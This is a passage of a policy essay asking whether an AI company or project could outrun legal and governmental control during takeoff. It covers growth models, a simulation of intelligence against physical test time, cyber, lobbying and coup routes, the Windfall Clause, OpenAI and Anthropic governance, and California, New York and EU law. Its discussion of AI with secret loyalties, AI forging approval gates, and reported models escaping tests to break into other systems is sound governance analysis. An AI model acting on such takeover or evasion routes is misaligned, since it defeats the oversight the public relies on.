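The leader would also have to give up some income. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third. That loss could be tolerable if economies were doubling every year or faster.

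Forethought takes the spread of technology more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping foreign factories build robots, which those factories would then own. The government would have to block many profitable sales to prevent this. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to stop once AI systems did all the sensitive work, because no human would know the secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone, given a head start of years or perhaps months, if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. That condition assumes there would be no outside control,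 which is the question here.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled competition between a leading and a following economy. The leader starts with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware. Whether the gap then closes or widens depends on how strongly each gain feeds the next, for example when wider use of AI produces lessons that improve it, or when extra income pays for more chips. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's by year 20.

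| Length of the initial advantage | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap when investment adjusts quickly | When it adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

An advantage eight times as long raises the share by only 16 to 20 percentage points, so in this model the strength of the feedback matters more than the length of the head start. The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has data on the strength of some feedbacks and Sytsma drew those values evenly from a range between zero and one. Sytsma also assumed that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The follower also has time to respond in the model. A 100-fold gap after 20 years means that the leader grows about 26 percentage points a year faster, which the follower's statisticians would notice early, and Sytsma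 found that the follower's countermeasures worked much better while the gap was small.

Forethought calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more machines, buildings and other physical capital than everyone else owns, which is about \$400 trillion worth. If it acquired \$1 trillion of capital and had nine months before a competitor caught up, doubling that capital every month would bring it to \$512 trillion. But Forethought estimated that capital would take about a year to double in the period just after human-level AI, and at that rate the company would need almost nine years. With a four-month lead, it would need to double its capital every two weeks. Forethought later judged such speeds more plausible because the company might first go through a software intelligence explosion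 and start building with much better AI. The company would still have to keep the government from intervening while it built an industrial base that it could convert to military use.

### Why intelligence may not make physical work fast

Military and economic dominance depend on building things. According to Sytsma's sources, setting up a chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years, and setting up a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Research on physical things is slow as well. Chemists may need weeks to make a candidate drug, and clinical trials take years.

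Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, generalizes this point in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), which argues that intelligence makes a big difference mainly where progress is slow anyway. To take over within days or weeks, an AI must already know enough or learn it quickly, and then quickly turn that knowledge into control over something powerful. A delay at either step would prevent a takeover that fast.

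In Luuk's simulation, an agent works through a pool of hypotheses. Some lead to advances, others are duds, and some become testable only after earlier discoveries. Each test takes a fixed time. The agent's intelligence, $\beta$, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. If a fraction $r$ of the pool is productive, the chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

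$$\pi(\beta)=\beta+(1-\beta)r$$

A "superintelligent" agent has $\beta=0.9$ and a "regular" one has $\beta=0.1$. If half the hypotheses are productive, their chances of choosing a productive one are 0.95 and 0.55, so the superintelligent agent is 1.7 times as fast. If 1% are productive, it is 8.3 times as fast. As the productive share $r$ approaches zero, the advantage approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

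Luuk ran six scenarios. The agent starts with 70% of the relevant knowledge in two of them and 10% in the other four. Some scenarios have approval gates, which make ten key tests take 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case. Times are in units of one digital test.

| Scenario | Duds per real hypothesis | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
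|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, easy search | 0 | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge available, hard search | 3 | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, no gates | 9 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with gates | 9 | 146 | 52 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no gates | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with gates | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

When the search is easy, even the regular agent finishes soon, so intelligence adds little. When the search is hard, the superintelligent agent is far ahead of the regular one, but each test in the physical scenario takes 100 times as long, so it still needs almost ten times the length of one test to finish. If a physical test took a week, the search would take about ten weeks, which a project could fit into a one-year takeoff but not a two-week one.

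The ceiling of nine comes from Luuk's choice of agents, not from evidence about AI. Against a "naive" agent with $\beta=0.009$, the ceiling is 100, and the measured speed-up in the physical scenario is 55. The fixed time per test matters more, because a very capable AI might invent instruments that make later tests quicker. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves this out. The AI might also run many tests at once, although that helps less when each test depends on the previous result. The argument therefore makes a two-week route through new physical technology look unlikely, but it gives little indication of what an AI could build in a year or two.

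Luuk accepts that it does not cover purely digital routes. In the digital scenario without gates, the speed-up is large and the timescale is short. If a test took an hour, the superintelligent agent would finish before the end of the day. Gates make the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the regular agent 1.6 times slower, so Luuk recommends rules such as requiring two people and a physical key for dangerous actions. But the simulated agent cannot get around a gate. If a real AI could forge the approval or find a flaw in the software that checks it, the delay would disappear. Luuk replies that the AI would have to find such a flaw, gain the access to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that each step depends on how engineers built the particular system.

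### Cyber operations

Hacking is the clearest example of a digital route. It needs computing power, a way into the target and enough secrecy to avoid an early response, and it could take hours or days. Forethought mentions sabotaging competitors' work as one way a company could entrench its lead, so a cyber operation could take a project past its rivals before any factory opened.

A government could still stop a project that had broken into its computers, by sending police to the project's offices or cutting its power. To prevent this, the project would need to disrupt the government's communications for as long as the government kept trying, or move its AI to data centres abroad whose owners would protect it.

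Nuclear forces are even harder to hack. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but suggests that AI-discovered vulnerabilities could confuse or delay them. A delay helps only an attacker that already has the missiles and knows where its targets are, so cyber operations would support a military bid for dominance but could not replace one.

### Persuasion and lobbying

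A company might convince the government not to enforce rules against it. Forethought describes a company that lobbies fiercely, fights competition cases in court, warns that any disruption would damage the economy, and encourages the government to rely on its services. This takes money, lawyers and months or years, but no soldiers and very little secrecy.

Luuk argues that well-designed institutions limit what an AI can gain by manipulating people. If moving money or launching a weapon requires independent approval from several officials, deceiving one of them achieves little. This is a good defence against fraud, but lobbying can remove the approval rule. Luuk notes that companies already have a commercial incentive to weaken approval steps that slow their products.

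Comparing response time with the window also doesn't work for lobbying, because the window opens with a detectable breach and lobbying is usually legal. A company can persuade a legislature to repeal a safety rule, or a ministry to stop inspecting, without breaching anything. If it later does something that used to be illegal, there may be nobody with the authority to respond.

### Seizing a state from within

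A small group could also take over the state and use its police, courts and army, rather than opposing the state as in the routes described so far. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI would make this easier because it removes the need for human cooperation. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers who will fire and officials who will carry out orders. Enough refusals can stop a coup, but AI systems doing those jobs may not refuse.

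AI could help a small group seize power in three ways. First, leaders of a government or company could openly build an AI workforce that obeys them personally. Second, someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, so that they seem to follow the law until the coup. Those systems might pass the loyalty on to the successors they help design. Third, a few people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at planning, hacking or weapons design. The force required may be small, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

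This kind of coup is possible only if armed forces and ministries already depend on AI, and armies buy equipment slowly. In the two-week case, soldiers would still be human and could refuse to take part. In the twenty-year case, governments would replace their systems several times, and someone could plant a hidden loyalty in the AI each time, although inspectors would also have many chances to find it. A slow takeoff therefore protects less against this route than against the others.

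The group does not need superintelligent AI either. Luuk observes that autocrats of ordinary ability have done enormous harm because they inherited powerful institutions. The state's power to arrest a company's executives, which is the usual reassurance, offers no protection if the person who commands the police is part of the plot.

A coup could also remove the main obstacle to the United States outgrowing the rest of the world. Forethought doubts that the country would block profitable sales of technology, because its companies compete and many of its citizens would object. A group that ran the government and the economy through obedient AI could forbid those sales.

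### When a company outgrows its regulator

A company could escape its own government's control years before it could rival the rest of the world's economic or military power. Suppose that by month eight of the one-year takeoff, the government relies on the leading company's AI to pay pensions and defend its networks, so ministers no longer dare to switch it off. If the company owns \$1 trillion of physical capital, and that capital doubles every year, it would need almost nine more years to match the rest of the world's \$400 trillion. During those years it could ignore domestic rules but would still be vulnerable to foreign embargoes and armies.

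Competition would make the leading company's position less secure. If the second company is four months behind, in month twelve it can offer the service the leader offered in month eight, and the government could then switch suppliers and enforce the law. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to keep its rivals from catching up, and a regulator has a reason to keep a second supplier in business.

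These differences also change the earlier test of a 90-day response, which assumed that the enforcer loses its power on the last day of takeoff. In the two-week case, the police and the power grid would still be there on day 15. If the company needed six months to make itself indispensable, the window would be about 180 days, and the response would arrive halfway through it. If its AI could paralyse the government's communications on day three, the window would be three days. In the twenty-year case, a government that became dependent in year eight would have eight years. A 90-day response fits easily into that window, but each year of dependence makes it harder to carry out, and ministers who wait for proof of danger may find that it is no longer practical.

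## Testing contracts and company charters signed in advance

A project that has become indispensable to its government has little reason to accept new limits. Before then, it needs investors, staff and public goodwill, and nobody knows whether it will win. At that stage, a company can bind itself through a contract with an outside body or through its charter, which sets out who controls it.

### Why early promises are cheap and hard to write

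A company that probably won't win gives up little by promising to share the winnings. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), published by Forethought, gives an example with two rivals that each have an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, or they could agree in advance to take 5,000 each. The essay assumes that each side values its resources by order of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, and sharing gives each side fifty times that.

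As one side pulls ahead, it demands more. With the same numbers, a rival with a chance $p$ of winning values the gamble at $10{,}000^p$ units.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite would accept | Least the other side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 units | 100 units |
| 75% | 1,000 units | 10 units |
| 90% | about 4,000 units | about 2.5 units |
| 99% | about 9,100 units | about 1.1 units |

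Both sides would accept an even split until the favourite's chance of winning reaches about 92%. At 99%, the favourite would give up at most 9% of the total.

This model fits companies less well than states. An investor with shares in several AI companies gets paid whichever of them wins. Anyone who values each extra unit equally would also gain nothing by signing, because they would value the even gamble at about 5,000 units, which is what the deal offers. Founders and staff whose wealth is tied up in one company have more reason to share.

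The Forethought essay also considers private deals, such as one person paying another if private owners can claim resources in space by 2060. Even these deals are hard to enforce, because an escrow account can't hold wealth that doesn't exist yet and courts might not recognise a commitment of future income. Early deals also commit people before they have had time to think about what they want, so the essay suggests expiry dates and conditions that void the deal.

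A promise is easier to make when the parties don't know how things will turn out, but that ignorance also makes the contract harder to write. A contract can specify what each side owes in every case only if someone can list the cases. O'Keefe, in *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, points out that the parties may not know which outcome will occur, or even what the possible outcomes are. They may also have no experience of an outcome they did foresee.

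### The Windfall Clause

One way around the drafting problem is to tie the promise to a number that will still be meaningful after the world has changed. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if those profits become larger than any company has ever earned. The trigger is a company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so nobody has to decide whether a system counts as advanced AI.

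The payments rise in brackets, like income tax. The rates are illustrative, and O'Keefe and colleagues expected a final version to look quite different.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of \$5 trillion in 2060, when world output is \$268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first \$268 billion, 1% on the next \$2.412 trillion (\$24.12 billion), and 20% on the remaining \$2.32 trillion (\$464 billion). The total is \$488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

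No company is close to paying sums like these. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing. World output is now somewhat above \$110 trillion, so payments would start at an annual profit of about \$110 billion. Anthropic's operating income in the second quarter of 2026 was \$1.0 billion, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026).

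The other party to the contract, called the "distributor", receives the money and spends it for the public good. O'Keefe and colleagues left the distributor's design open but wanted it to be effective, accountable and legitimate. They suggested options such as electing its decision-makers or letting individuals challenge its choices in court.

Company directors have a duty to act in the company's interest, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars might seem illegal. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts usually defer to directors' judgement but expect donations to be reasonable. The courts take guidance on what is reasonable from federal tax law, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In one case they approved a gift to a museum worth 15–17% of the company's net income, by one side's valuation.

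A large payment under the Windfall Clause could exceed such limits. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. In their example, a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of owing \$488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is \$649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Stock options can also turn out to be worth far more than expected when they were granted. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than \$5.3 billion, although the company had been valued at \$100 million earlier that year.

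This defence gets weaker as AI improves. If the same company had a 50% chance of owing the same payments starting in five years, the expected cost would be about \$1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. Its directors would be less willing to sign, and a court would have more reason to call the gift unreasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore considered the project urgent.

The scheme also suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. Its designers thought profits were unlikely to jump quickly from the lowest bracket to the third, so a signatory would get used to small payments before it owed large ones. But in the one-year takeoff, profits might make that jump between two sets of annual accounts, and in the two-week takeoff, the leader would finish before closing its accounts for the year.

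A bigger limitation is that the clause covers only money. The company in the 2060 example would still have 90% of its profit and all of its control over the AI after paying in full. A project that used its best systems for its own research or for a political plot, instead of selling access to them, might never earn a windfall.

### Would the winner pay?

A company facing a bill of this size would look for ways to avoid it, such as moving the profits to a subsidiary or paying them out to shareholders first. The contract can cover subsidiaries by counting the whole group's profits, and Delaware law already stops a company from paying dividends out of money it owes to others. The company could also sell its AI to another company that had not signed the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would lose money if the company sold for less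 than full value.

That reply works if the buyer pays a price that reflects the coming windfall. An early sale, while most people still doubt that the windfall will come, could transfer the AI cheaply and leave the distributor with almost nothing. Reinvestment could also keep payments low. Rent for computing power counts as a cost at once, so a company that spends all its revenue on it reports no profit. Buying chips lowers profit gradually, over the years the company uses them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's reading of the registration document for the company's share listing, puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly \$800 billion. A company with plans on that scale could spend all its revenue for years without doing anything improper. Basing payments on the company's market value would close this gap, but the company might then owe money in a year when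 it made no profit.

If the company breaks the contract, the distributor has to go to court, and in England the remedies look weak. English courts award damages for losses that both sides could see were reasonably likely when they signed, and they disregard speculative chances. If the company sold its most promising system to an outsider two years before the windfall, the distributor would have to persuade a judge that the company had been on course to earn more than 1% of world output, using technical evidence that the company holds.

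The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but English judges don't do this for a pure gift, or where they think money is an adequate remedy. They also won't force a company to break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. So defaulting may cost less than paying. A signatory that owes \$488 billion and thinks there is a 30% chance a court will make it pay in full would expect to lose \$146 billion plus legal fees by defaulting.

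Better drafting would help somewhat. The distributor could give something of value in return so that the promise is no longer a gift. The company could promise a special class of shares. A court is more likely to order the company to hand these over because nobody can buy them elsewhere. A panel of AI experts could decide how likely the windfall had been. The parties could also declare in the contract that a windfall is not speculative, though a court might strike out that declaration as a penalty if it led to enormous damages.

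The clause could also make the race worse if a chief executive controls where the money goes. In the 2060 example, a chief executive who owns 2% of the company would be entitled to about \$90 billion of the profit left after the payment. If the chief executive also chose which causes received the \$488 billion, they would control more than six times as much money after winning. Chief executives who care more about their causes than about personal wealth would then have a stronger reason to win.

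An independent distributor would remove most of this incentive, but the more independent it is, the less a founder gets from signing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving companies some influence over the spending to get them to sign, and they note that American courts have tolerated managers who direct donations to their favourite charities.

If an independent body distributed the money, the clause might even make the race less intense, since a company that must give away much of its winnings gains less by cutting corners to win. Paolo Bova, Jonas Emanuel Müller and Benjamin Harack examined this in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), using a game-theoretic model in which competition pushes firms to deploy powerful AI before it is safe. When given the option of joining a clause, firms benefited from doing so in a wide range of scenarios, and they joined more often when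 the competition was more dangerous. They rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning one another's capabilities. These results are encouraging about firms' incentive to sign, but the model leaves out the possibility that a firm could hide its profits or become too powerful for courts to enforce the clause.

### Agreeing now to be bound by later decisions

The Windfall Clause fixes its terms in advance and hopes that they will still make sense. O'Keefe recommends that parties also agree to be bound by some decisions that someone will make later, when more is known. The agreement sets standards for those decisions, so that the later decision-maker has limited freedom. Contract law already has several tools for this:

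- An option keeps an offer open, so that the other party can accept it later.
- A contractual standard, such as a duty to use "best efforts", lets the parties' obligations vary with the circumstances.
- Impossibility doctrines release parties when circumstances change dramatically. In one American case, a wartime ban on night lighting made a rented neon sign useless to its renter.
- A renegotiation clause reopens the terms after a specified event. A 1994 model agreement with Qatar required new talks if a change in the law upset the contract's "economic equilibrium".
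- Third-party resolution leaves disputes to an expert, a standing board or an arbitrator.

Some of these tools could help a winner escape its obligations. Takeoff would change circumstances more than a lighting ban, so the leading project could argue that it no longer owes anything. Renegotiation is also risky, as O'Keefe warns, because a party that has become much stronger since signing can hold out for better terms. The remedy is to decide in advance what happens if the talks fail, for instance by requiring the stronger party to pay a large sum. That penalty gives the stronger party a reason to compromise only while someone can still collect it.

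A standing board looks more useful when time is short. Construction companies often appoint a board of three experts at the start of a project, so that people who already know the work can settle disputes quickly. In the illustrative 90-day response, the enforcer takes 45 days to decide. If a board took five days instead, the whole response would take 50. That would still be too slow for the two-week takeoff, but in the one-year case it would leave time to act even if the company hid its breach for ten months. That time could be lost again if the company ignored the ruling, because the other party would have to ask a court to enforce it.

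### How OpenAI's promises changed

OpenAI made two promises of this kind while it was small. In 2019 it capped its investors' profits. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. It also gave Microsoft, its main investor, access to its technology only until it reached AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI, a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

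OpenAI removed the profit caps when it restructured in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in place of its claim to all profits above the caps. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reports that these shares were worth \$130 billion at the time. Microsoft's 27% stake was worth \$135 billion, so the Foundation's stake was about 26%.

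Whether the public lost from the restructuring depends on how much OpenAI earns. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have let investors take \$1 trillion. If OpenAI generated \$1 trillion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, but its 26% stake would give it \$260 billion. If OpenAI generated \$10 trillion, the non-profit would have received \$9 trillion under the caps, but its stake would give it only \$2.6 trillion. The public therefore loses most in the winner-takes-all outcome for which OpenAI designed the caps. The non-profit will get additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could matter in a twenty-year takeoff but would come too late in a one-year takeoff.

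The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had more success than any contract. OpenAI needed their consent, and after months of negotiation it agreed to keep the non-profit Foundation in control. Under the agreed terms, the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether such terms are being followed, because a committee that never halts a release may have found nothing wrong or may be unwilling to use its power.

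The AGI clause lasted only a little longer than the profit cap. At first, Microsoft would lose its rights once OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to confirm any declaration, and Microsoft secured rights to the technology until 2032. This was a version of third-party resolution, which O'Keefe had recommended. The panel never had a declaration to review. WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026) reports that the companies deleted the clause in April 2026, six months after revising it. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

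Both companies had good commercial reasons to remove the clause. OpenAI wanted to sell its models through other cloud providers, and Microsoft wanted assurance that a declaration of AGI would not cut it off. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times. Neither company broke a promise, because the parties to a contract can change it whenever they all agree. O'Keefe notes that they usually can't give up that right in the contract itself. The public had no vote on removing the clause, even if it protected them from having a single investor control AGI.

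A contract meant to benefit outsiders therefore needs a party that has nothing to gain from releasing the company. A distributor under the Windfall Clause fits this better than a commercial partner does. But the distributor could still accept a smaller, certain sum to end the contract, much as Microsoft gave up exclusivity.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether an early donor, who had given \$38 million in OpenAI's first years, could hold it to its original purpose. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that Musk sued in February 2024, alleging that the company's leaders "stole a charity". He asked the court to return more than \$130 billion to the non-profit, remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman from the leadership, and undo the restructuring.

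On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury deliberated for about 90 minutes and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The time limits were three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The jury found that Musk had known of the relevant conduct as early as 2021. The court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk announced an appeal, and an antitrust claim remained open.

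Musk told the court that suspecting someone might steal your car is different from having it stolen. His objection has some force even if the jury was right about the dates, because a person who sues at the first sign of a change may have no loss to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting for proof. A distributor would face the same difficulty if a signatory to the Windfall Clause gradually moved its research to a partner that the clause didn't bind. A contract could reduce the problem by listing the acts that count as a breach and requiring regular disclosure.

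OpenAI argued that it had made no commitment to remain a non-profit when it accepted Musk's donations. The Windfall Clause would avoid this kind of dispute because it is a written contract with a named recipient, and small early payments would be evidence that the company intended to be bound by it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A charter can work faster than a lawsuit because it gives power to people inside the company. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive without asking anyone's permission. Five days later he was back, and two of the three directors responsible for the dismissal had resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they could not run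 the company without its money and workforce.

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, had by then set up a body meant to be more robust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A special class of shares, Class T, lets its trustees elect company directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a design in which the number of directors they elect gradually rises. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this should help them balance the public's interests against those of shareholders.

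By autumn 2026 the Trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (LessWrong user loops, 2026) found that a director had resigned in May and that the Trust had not named a replacement by early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive normally entitled to break a tie. The Trust had the power to restore its majority but went without it for about five months, which is a long time in a one-year takeoff.

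The public listing in November 2026 added a second centre of power. The Legal 500 reports that the first draft of the registration document gave the founders no special share. A later draft created one for a company owned by the seven co-founders, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the founders can't agree, its votes are cast in proportion to those of the other shareholders. The Trust still elects its four directors and can remove them. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it appoints.

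The founders can also get rid of the Trust if all seven consent and a majority of voting shareholders agree, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute, such as one over delaying a model for extra tests. They would have a lot of money at stake, since each founder's holding is worth more than \$20 billion and the 5,300 employees hold an estimated \$232 billion in total. Anthropic's charter would also give them a procedure to follow, which OpenAI's staff and investors lacked when they improvised their campaign in 2023.

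The unanimity requirement protects the Trust because a single founder who sides with the trustees can save it. This protection is weaker if the founders think alike, as a group that left OpenAI together to start a company may well do. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes a further safeguard. Even if someone who did not share the company's mission acquired the Class T shares, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions.

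Those provisions permit caution but require little of it. On 29 July 2026 a Delaware court ruled in *Drakes Landing* that directors of a public benefit corporation need not get the highest price for shareholders when control of the company changes hands. The National Law Review's *Delaware Court Confirms- PBC Directors Need Not Maximize Shareholder Value* explains that the law protects such directors if they are informed, have no conflicts of interest, and make a choice that a person of sound judgement could approve. Anthropic's board could therefore delay a profitable model without much fear of a lawsuit, but the same protection would cover a decision to release it after weighing the risks.

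The Trust has yet to face a public test in which it disagrees with Anthropic's founders. Its supporters can cite the company's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley told NPR that agreement between the Trust and the founders had helped them delay its release, at a time when they felt they were leading. But the founders wanted the delay, so the Trust was not constraining them.

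Such a disagreement is easy to imagine. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic presents AI that improves AI as the core of its business in its registration document, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. At the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and said "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure". Nobody could sue to enforce this promise, so whether it is kept depends on the founders and the Trust.

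### Court time and takeoff time

The recent cases give a rough idea of how long courts take. The table compares those times with the three illustrative takeoffs, generously assuming that the breach happens on the first day.

| Step | Time taken | Two-week takeoff | One-year takeoff | Twenty-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's request for an interim order, to the ruling | about 3 months | over | a quarter of the way through | 1% of the way through |
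| The disputed deal in *Drakes Landing*, to the ruling | about 18 months | over | over for 6 months | 8% |
| Musk's lawsuit, to the verdict | about 27 months | over | over for 15 months | 11% |
| Musk's knowledge of the conduct, to the verdict | about 5 years | over | over for 4 years | 25% |

The plaintiffs lost at each of these steps, so the times cover only the wait for a decision. A plaintiff who won would also have to wait for appeals, and then for someone to carry out the order. Courts can issue emergency orders within days, but a judge is more likely to do so for a familiar kind of harm than for a claim that a company is about to escape the law.

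In the twenty-year takeoff, even a five-year lawsuit could finish in time if the company has not made itself indispensable by then. In the one-year takeoff, an ordinary lawsuit would finish too late, so a contract would have no effect without a standing board or an interim order. In the two-week takeoff, only people who already hold power inside the company could act in time. OpenAI's directors acted that quickly in 2023, but the people they depended on overruled them within the same two weeks.

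The attorneys general had an advantage that Musk lacked, because OpenAI could not safely complete its restructuring until they agreed, and each month of negotiation delayed the company. A contract or charter can create the same delay by forbidding a specified step, such as a very large training run or the transfer of a model, until an outside body approves it. A 90-day review would then delay the project by 90 days. Anthropic's charter requires the company to notify the Trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model, but not to wait for the Trust's consent. The trustees can object, but the transfer can go ahead while they decide.

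## Testing public law and state power

A company's charter can require approval before a training run, but the company's owners can usually amend the charter. A government can impose the same requirement on every developer and enforce it with fines, prison or the police, though few governments had done so by late 2026.

### What existing law covers

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI, and notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law covers "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million.

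A company that keeps its best model to itself avoids the most visible duty in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The law requires a developer to publish a report on a model, including its assessments of catastrophic risk, by the time it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. No report is due if only the company's own staff and AI systems use the model.

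The law still places some requirements on internal use. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Staff who work on safety incidents can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

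So officials in California could learn that a company had a dangerous internal model, but they could do little about it. The attorney general can seek at most \$1 million per violation, which is what Anthropic made in operating income roughly every two hours in the second quarter of 2026. The law also gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than \$1 billion of property. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also count. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes how models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got onto the internet during tests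 in 2026 and broke into other organisations' systems. A developer might not have to report such a break-in if it injured nobody and did far less than \$1 billion of damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines deployment as California does and also requires summaries of the risks from internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and raises the maximum fine to \$3 million for repeat violations. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence and applies to internal models, but the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company could also stay outside the law by keeping its best model out of New York.

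The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or make them withdraw a model. But these duties apply to models on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. An unreleased model that writes the code for a company's next product might well count as essential, but a project that sold nothing in Europe could much more easily argue that the Act did not cover its model.

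Computing power is an unreliable basis for any of these laws. If a developer trained the leading model with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, neither state law would cover it. California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change it.

### Proposals to reach internal models

Anthropic supported both state laws, but by mid-2026 its chief executive thought they were too weak. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared advanced AI to aircraft and proposed mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block the release of a model that failed, but the company could still use that model to build the next one. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government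 should block dangerous AI*, his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

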